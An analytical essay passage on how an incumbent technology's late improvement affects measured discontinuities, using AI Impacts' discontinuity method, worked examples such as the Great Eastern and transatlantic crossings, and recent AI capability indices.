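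Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, used a better sample for this purpose. They studied all 36 platform technologies in seven markets, defining a platform by its distinct scientific principle, such as incandescence or fluorescence in lighting. Their hypotheses are about who introduces new technologies and who disrupts markets, not whether threatened technologies improve faster. But they found that most technologies improve irregularly, with long periods of no progress followed by large gains.

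Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps. After almost 20 years they improved enough to regain it. This could be the sailing ship effect or a coincidence, because if technologies improve in spurts anyway, some spurts will happen to follow a rival's arrival. If large improvements happened at random about once every ten years, there would be a 63% chance of at least one in the decade after a rival appeared. Researchers could test whether more than coincidence is involved by comparing how often spurts occurred before and after each rival arrived, across a complete sample like this one.

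## How an improving incumbent changes the size of a measured jump

A late surge by the incumbent also affects measurements of how suddenly technology advances. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made such measurements for ships, bridges, explosives and many other technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept extending until 2020.

AI Impacts studied jumps in other technologies to inform forecasts about AI. Researchers disagree about whether AI will reach human-level ability gradually or in a sudden jump, and a jump would make it easier for one group to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. AI Impacts reasoned that the frequency of jumps in other technologies would give forecasters a starting estimate of how likely one is in AI, which they could then adjust using evidence about AI itself.

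### Measuring a jump in years

For each technology, the researchers chose a measure such as tonnage, collected historical records and estimated the past rate of progress. They then calculated how many years early each new record arrived:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development raises it to 800 today. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If past progress was exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms, so that every doubling counts equally.

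AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100 years. It calls a discontinuity robust if its researchers judged that the new value lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump that was more than ten years ahead of the trend, and 15 had at least one that was more than a hundred years ahead. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but such jumps contributed about 14% of all progress.

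The researchers describe these figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in technology generally, because they mostly chose trends that looked discontinuous.

Nuño Sempere objected that the base rate of discontinuities is much higher than the 5% sometimes quoted in debates about AI. He reviewed the histories of 50 technologies, which he considered a random enough sample, and listed 12 of them (24%) as plausibly containing a big discontinuity. One reply accepted 24% as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but put the chance much lower for AI. Another pointed out that a jump at one particular moment in AI's development, such as when it reaches human level, is much less likely than a jump at some point in its history.

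Sempere's list is also hard to compare with AI Impacts' results, because he judged each history without calculating a trend. He counts the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a big discontinuity. AI Impacts' airspeed records start in 1903, so the first flight begins the trend and can't be a jump. The only jump of more than ten years in those records was a 19-year jump in 1956.

### A worked example

Suppose an incumbent scores 100 in year 0 and gains 2 points a year. An entrant appears in year 11 with a score of 200. The size of the jump depends on what the incumbent did in the meantime and on how we measure it:

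| Incumbent's progress | Last known record | Past rate used | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain of 2 a year | 120 in year 10 | 2 a year | 80/2 − 1 = 39 years |
| Threat raises the gain to 6 a year | 160 in year 10 | 2 a year | 40/2 − 1 = 19 years |
| Threat raises the gain to 6 a year | 160 in year 10 | 6 a year | 40/6 − 1 = about 5.7 years |
| Threat raises the gain to 6 a year, but we overlook the later records | 100 in year 0 | 2 a year | 100/2 − 11 = 39 years |

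The entrant is equally good in every row. Measured at the old rate, the jump differs by 20 years between the first two rows because the incumbent's surge added 40 points, which would otherwise have taken 20 years. Measured at the new rate, the jump falls below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and is no longer counted.

Whether those 20 years appear anywhere else depends on how often someone recorded the incumbent's score. If the score was recorded every year, each 6-point gain is only two years ahead of the old rate, so no single gain counts as a discontinuity. If the only record after year 0 is the score of 160 in year 10, that score counts as a 20-year discontinuity for the incumbent.

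Researchers working with old data may overlook earlier records. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person per day. Two obscure machines from 1747 and 1788 appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead, though AI Impacts suspects it is missing other early gins. If it had also missed the 1788 machine, it would have counted that machine's gain towards Whitney's.

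AI Impacts leaves the choice of rate to the researcher, who may treat a steepening trend as one exponential curve or as two straight lines. The choice matters most where jumps occur. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

I would choose the rate according to the question. A forecaster in year 10 who expects the surge to last should use the new rate, and would find the entrant only 5.7 years early. But 39 years is a better measure of the difference the entrant made, because without the entrant the incumbent would have scored only 120. This holds only if the threat caused the surge. Otherwise the incumbent would have reached 160 anyway.

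The example assumes that the incumbent's surge doesn't affect the entrant's score or its date of arrival. In practice the entrant's makers might work harder to beat a stronger incumbent. If they reached a score of 240 instead of 200, the jump measured at the old rate would be 39 years again.

Recent progress can change a real measurement by even more. AI Impacts calculates that the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the past trend in 1889 when compared with the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead when compared with the tallest freestanding structures still in existence. Cathedrals completed in 1874 and 1876 had set records among existing structures without beating the all-time record.

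### The Great Eastern

One of AI Impacts' ten large robust jumps came from the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship with sails, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts its tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, at 22,990. The largest Royal Navy battleship of 1852 measured 3,759 tons.

The researchers had no long record of the largest ships of every kind, so they used battleships instead. On an exponential baseline, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early by tonnage and 407 by weight.

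Even with an exponential baseline, the size of the jump depends on the period used to estimate growth. Measured from the 1852 battleship, a jump of 416 years implies that the record had been growing by about 0.4% a year. Between 1804 and 1852, the record grew about twice as fast, from 2,530 to 3,759 tons. At that rate, the same jump would be about 210 years.

The battleship records also fit a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening until the predicted size becomes infinite, in this case around 1869. On this baseline the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size. This doesn't show that the ship was ordinary, because no ship of 1858, however big, could be more than about 11 years ahead of a curve that reaches infinity around 1869.

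Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* avoids the problem by measuring how long a record stood, which requires no estimate of past progress. He found that no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length of 211 metres until 1899, which makes the *Great Eastern* 41 years early. However, this measure depends on how hard later builders tried to catch up.

For other technologies, Sempere did extrapolate from the past, and the size of the jump again depended on the shape of the curve he assumed. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit set a record for the fastest trip around the Earth. It came one year ahead of the trend if record times were falling in a straight line, but 27.5 years ahead if they were falling exponentially.

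The steepening battleship trend coincides with the spread of steam, but it isn't clear evidence of a sailing ship effect. The 1852 ship had steam engines itself, and its builders had lengthened it to fit them, so the records aren't a comparison of a sailing incumbent with a steam entrant. Navies also had their own reasons to want larger ships, which carried more guns and were harder to sink.

### Crossing the Atlantic

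Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts notes that the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam power was slower than a fast sailing ship. It therefore did not change the speed record for the crossing, although the steamship was one of the most important new technologies of the century.

An entrant that starts slower and improves gradually may never produce a large jump, because it passes the incumbent by a small margin. AI Impacts' records for carrying a military payload across the ocean fit this pattern. Between Columbus's second voyage in 1493 and the first non-stop flight in 1919, they include only one discontinuity, a ten-year one from the steamship *Oregon* in 1884. Any late improvement in sailing ships would have delayed when steam took the record, but there was probably no large jump for it to shrink.

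The aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 flew at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and was 351 years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Grace attributes the size of this jump to a threshold in range. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes could not fly far enough until 1919, and by then they had become much faster.

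Progress in steamships made this jump far smaller. According to Korzekwa, average crossing speeds doubled in roughly 300 years under sail and then in about 50 years under steam. The 351-year figure implies that liners had been gaining about 0.2 knots a year. Sailing ships had gained about 0.02 knots a year, starting from Columbus's 5.8 knots. If ships had kept improving at the sailing ships' rate, the same aeroplane would have been thousands of years early.

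By 1919, however, liners had been getting faster for about eighty years, and for most of that time there were no aeroplanes, so their improvement didn't depend on competition from aeroplanes.

### Rapid progress before an advance

Korzekwa thinks this happens often. When he investigated possible discontinuities, he was repeatedly surprised to find that rapid earlier progress removed the calculated jump or made it much smaller. The laser of 1960, for example, followed electrical discharge lamps and then the argon flash, an explosive light source from the 1940s. AI Impacts credits the argon flash with a jump of roughly 1,000 years in light intensity and finds no such jump for the laser. Penicillin followed a drug that people called the "magic bullet" because it was so much better than earlier treatments.

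This pattern differs from the sailing ship effect, which requires an entrant that people already know about. The scientists who developed the argon flash weren't defending older lamps against the laser, because nobody had built one yet. Korzekwa suggests other explanations. Progress was accelerating in many fields between 1700 and 2000, so almost any advance then followed unusually fast progress. A war can also increase research on a group of technologies at once. Or an existing method may stop improving, which forces people to search more widely and leads to several new methods.

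He did not test the pattern statistically, and his examples came mostly from candidates for discontinuities. He gave roughly even odds that at least one of his four proposed patterns was mostly wrong.

The cause of the incumbent's improvement doesn't affect the calculation, so a sailing ship effect would shrink a measured jump just as other rapid progress does. This is an inference from the formula, not one of AI Impacts' findings.

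### Jumps in AI

AI Impacts concluded from its early results that AI was not especially likely to advance in a large jump. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that AI is more prone to such jumps than other technologies, for example because AI systems might speed up their own improvement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas.) The researchers found none of these arguments convincing enough to put the chance of a large jump above the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, but they called the question open.

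Before the larger investigation, the researchers had confirmed only about five discontinuities. Afterward, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Neither of the investigation's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. The image recognition trend had only two years of past data as a baseline.

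The research group Epoch AI now has a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models came out, so it is uncertain when the old baseline ended.

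Non-reasoning models, the incumbent in this comparison, also seem to have improved faster around this time. Their best score in Epoch's data rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months to June 2024 and by 7.6 points in the next eight months. There is no good evidence that this was a sailing ship effect, although it looks like one. The first record in the later period came only 12 days after the release of the first reasoning models, too soon to be a response to it. OpenAI also made both the first reasoning models and the best non-reasoning model in the data, so it was unlikely to be defending one against the other. GPT-4's score, the starting point for the earlier period, is uncertain enough that an error in it could explain about half of the apparent acceleration.

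Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, shows how much one model's measured jump depends on the baseline. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), it scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's own index of AI capability, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash series and 12 points above a recent Flash model. But it only equalled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it did not raise the industry's record.

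Epoch's index gives a similar result. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 166 for Argon, below GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored about 155 seven months earlier. Measured from that model, Argon was about 1.3 years early at a past rate of 6 points a year, but only two or three months early at 14 points a year.

A large step for one company also doesn't mean that AI research as a whole has sped up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development, although AI now automates some parts of the work.

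None of these figures comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and hardly any jump on this index could. At 14 points a year, a model would have to beat the previous record by more than 140 points, but only about 108 points separate one of the weakest models of April 2023 in Epoch's data from the best model of June 2026.
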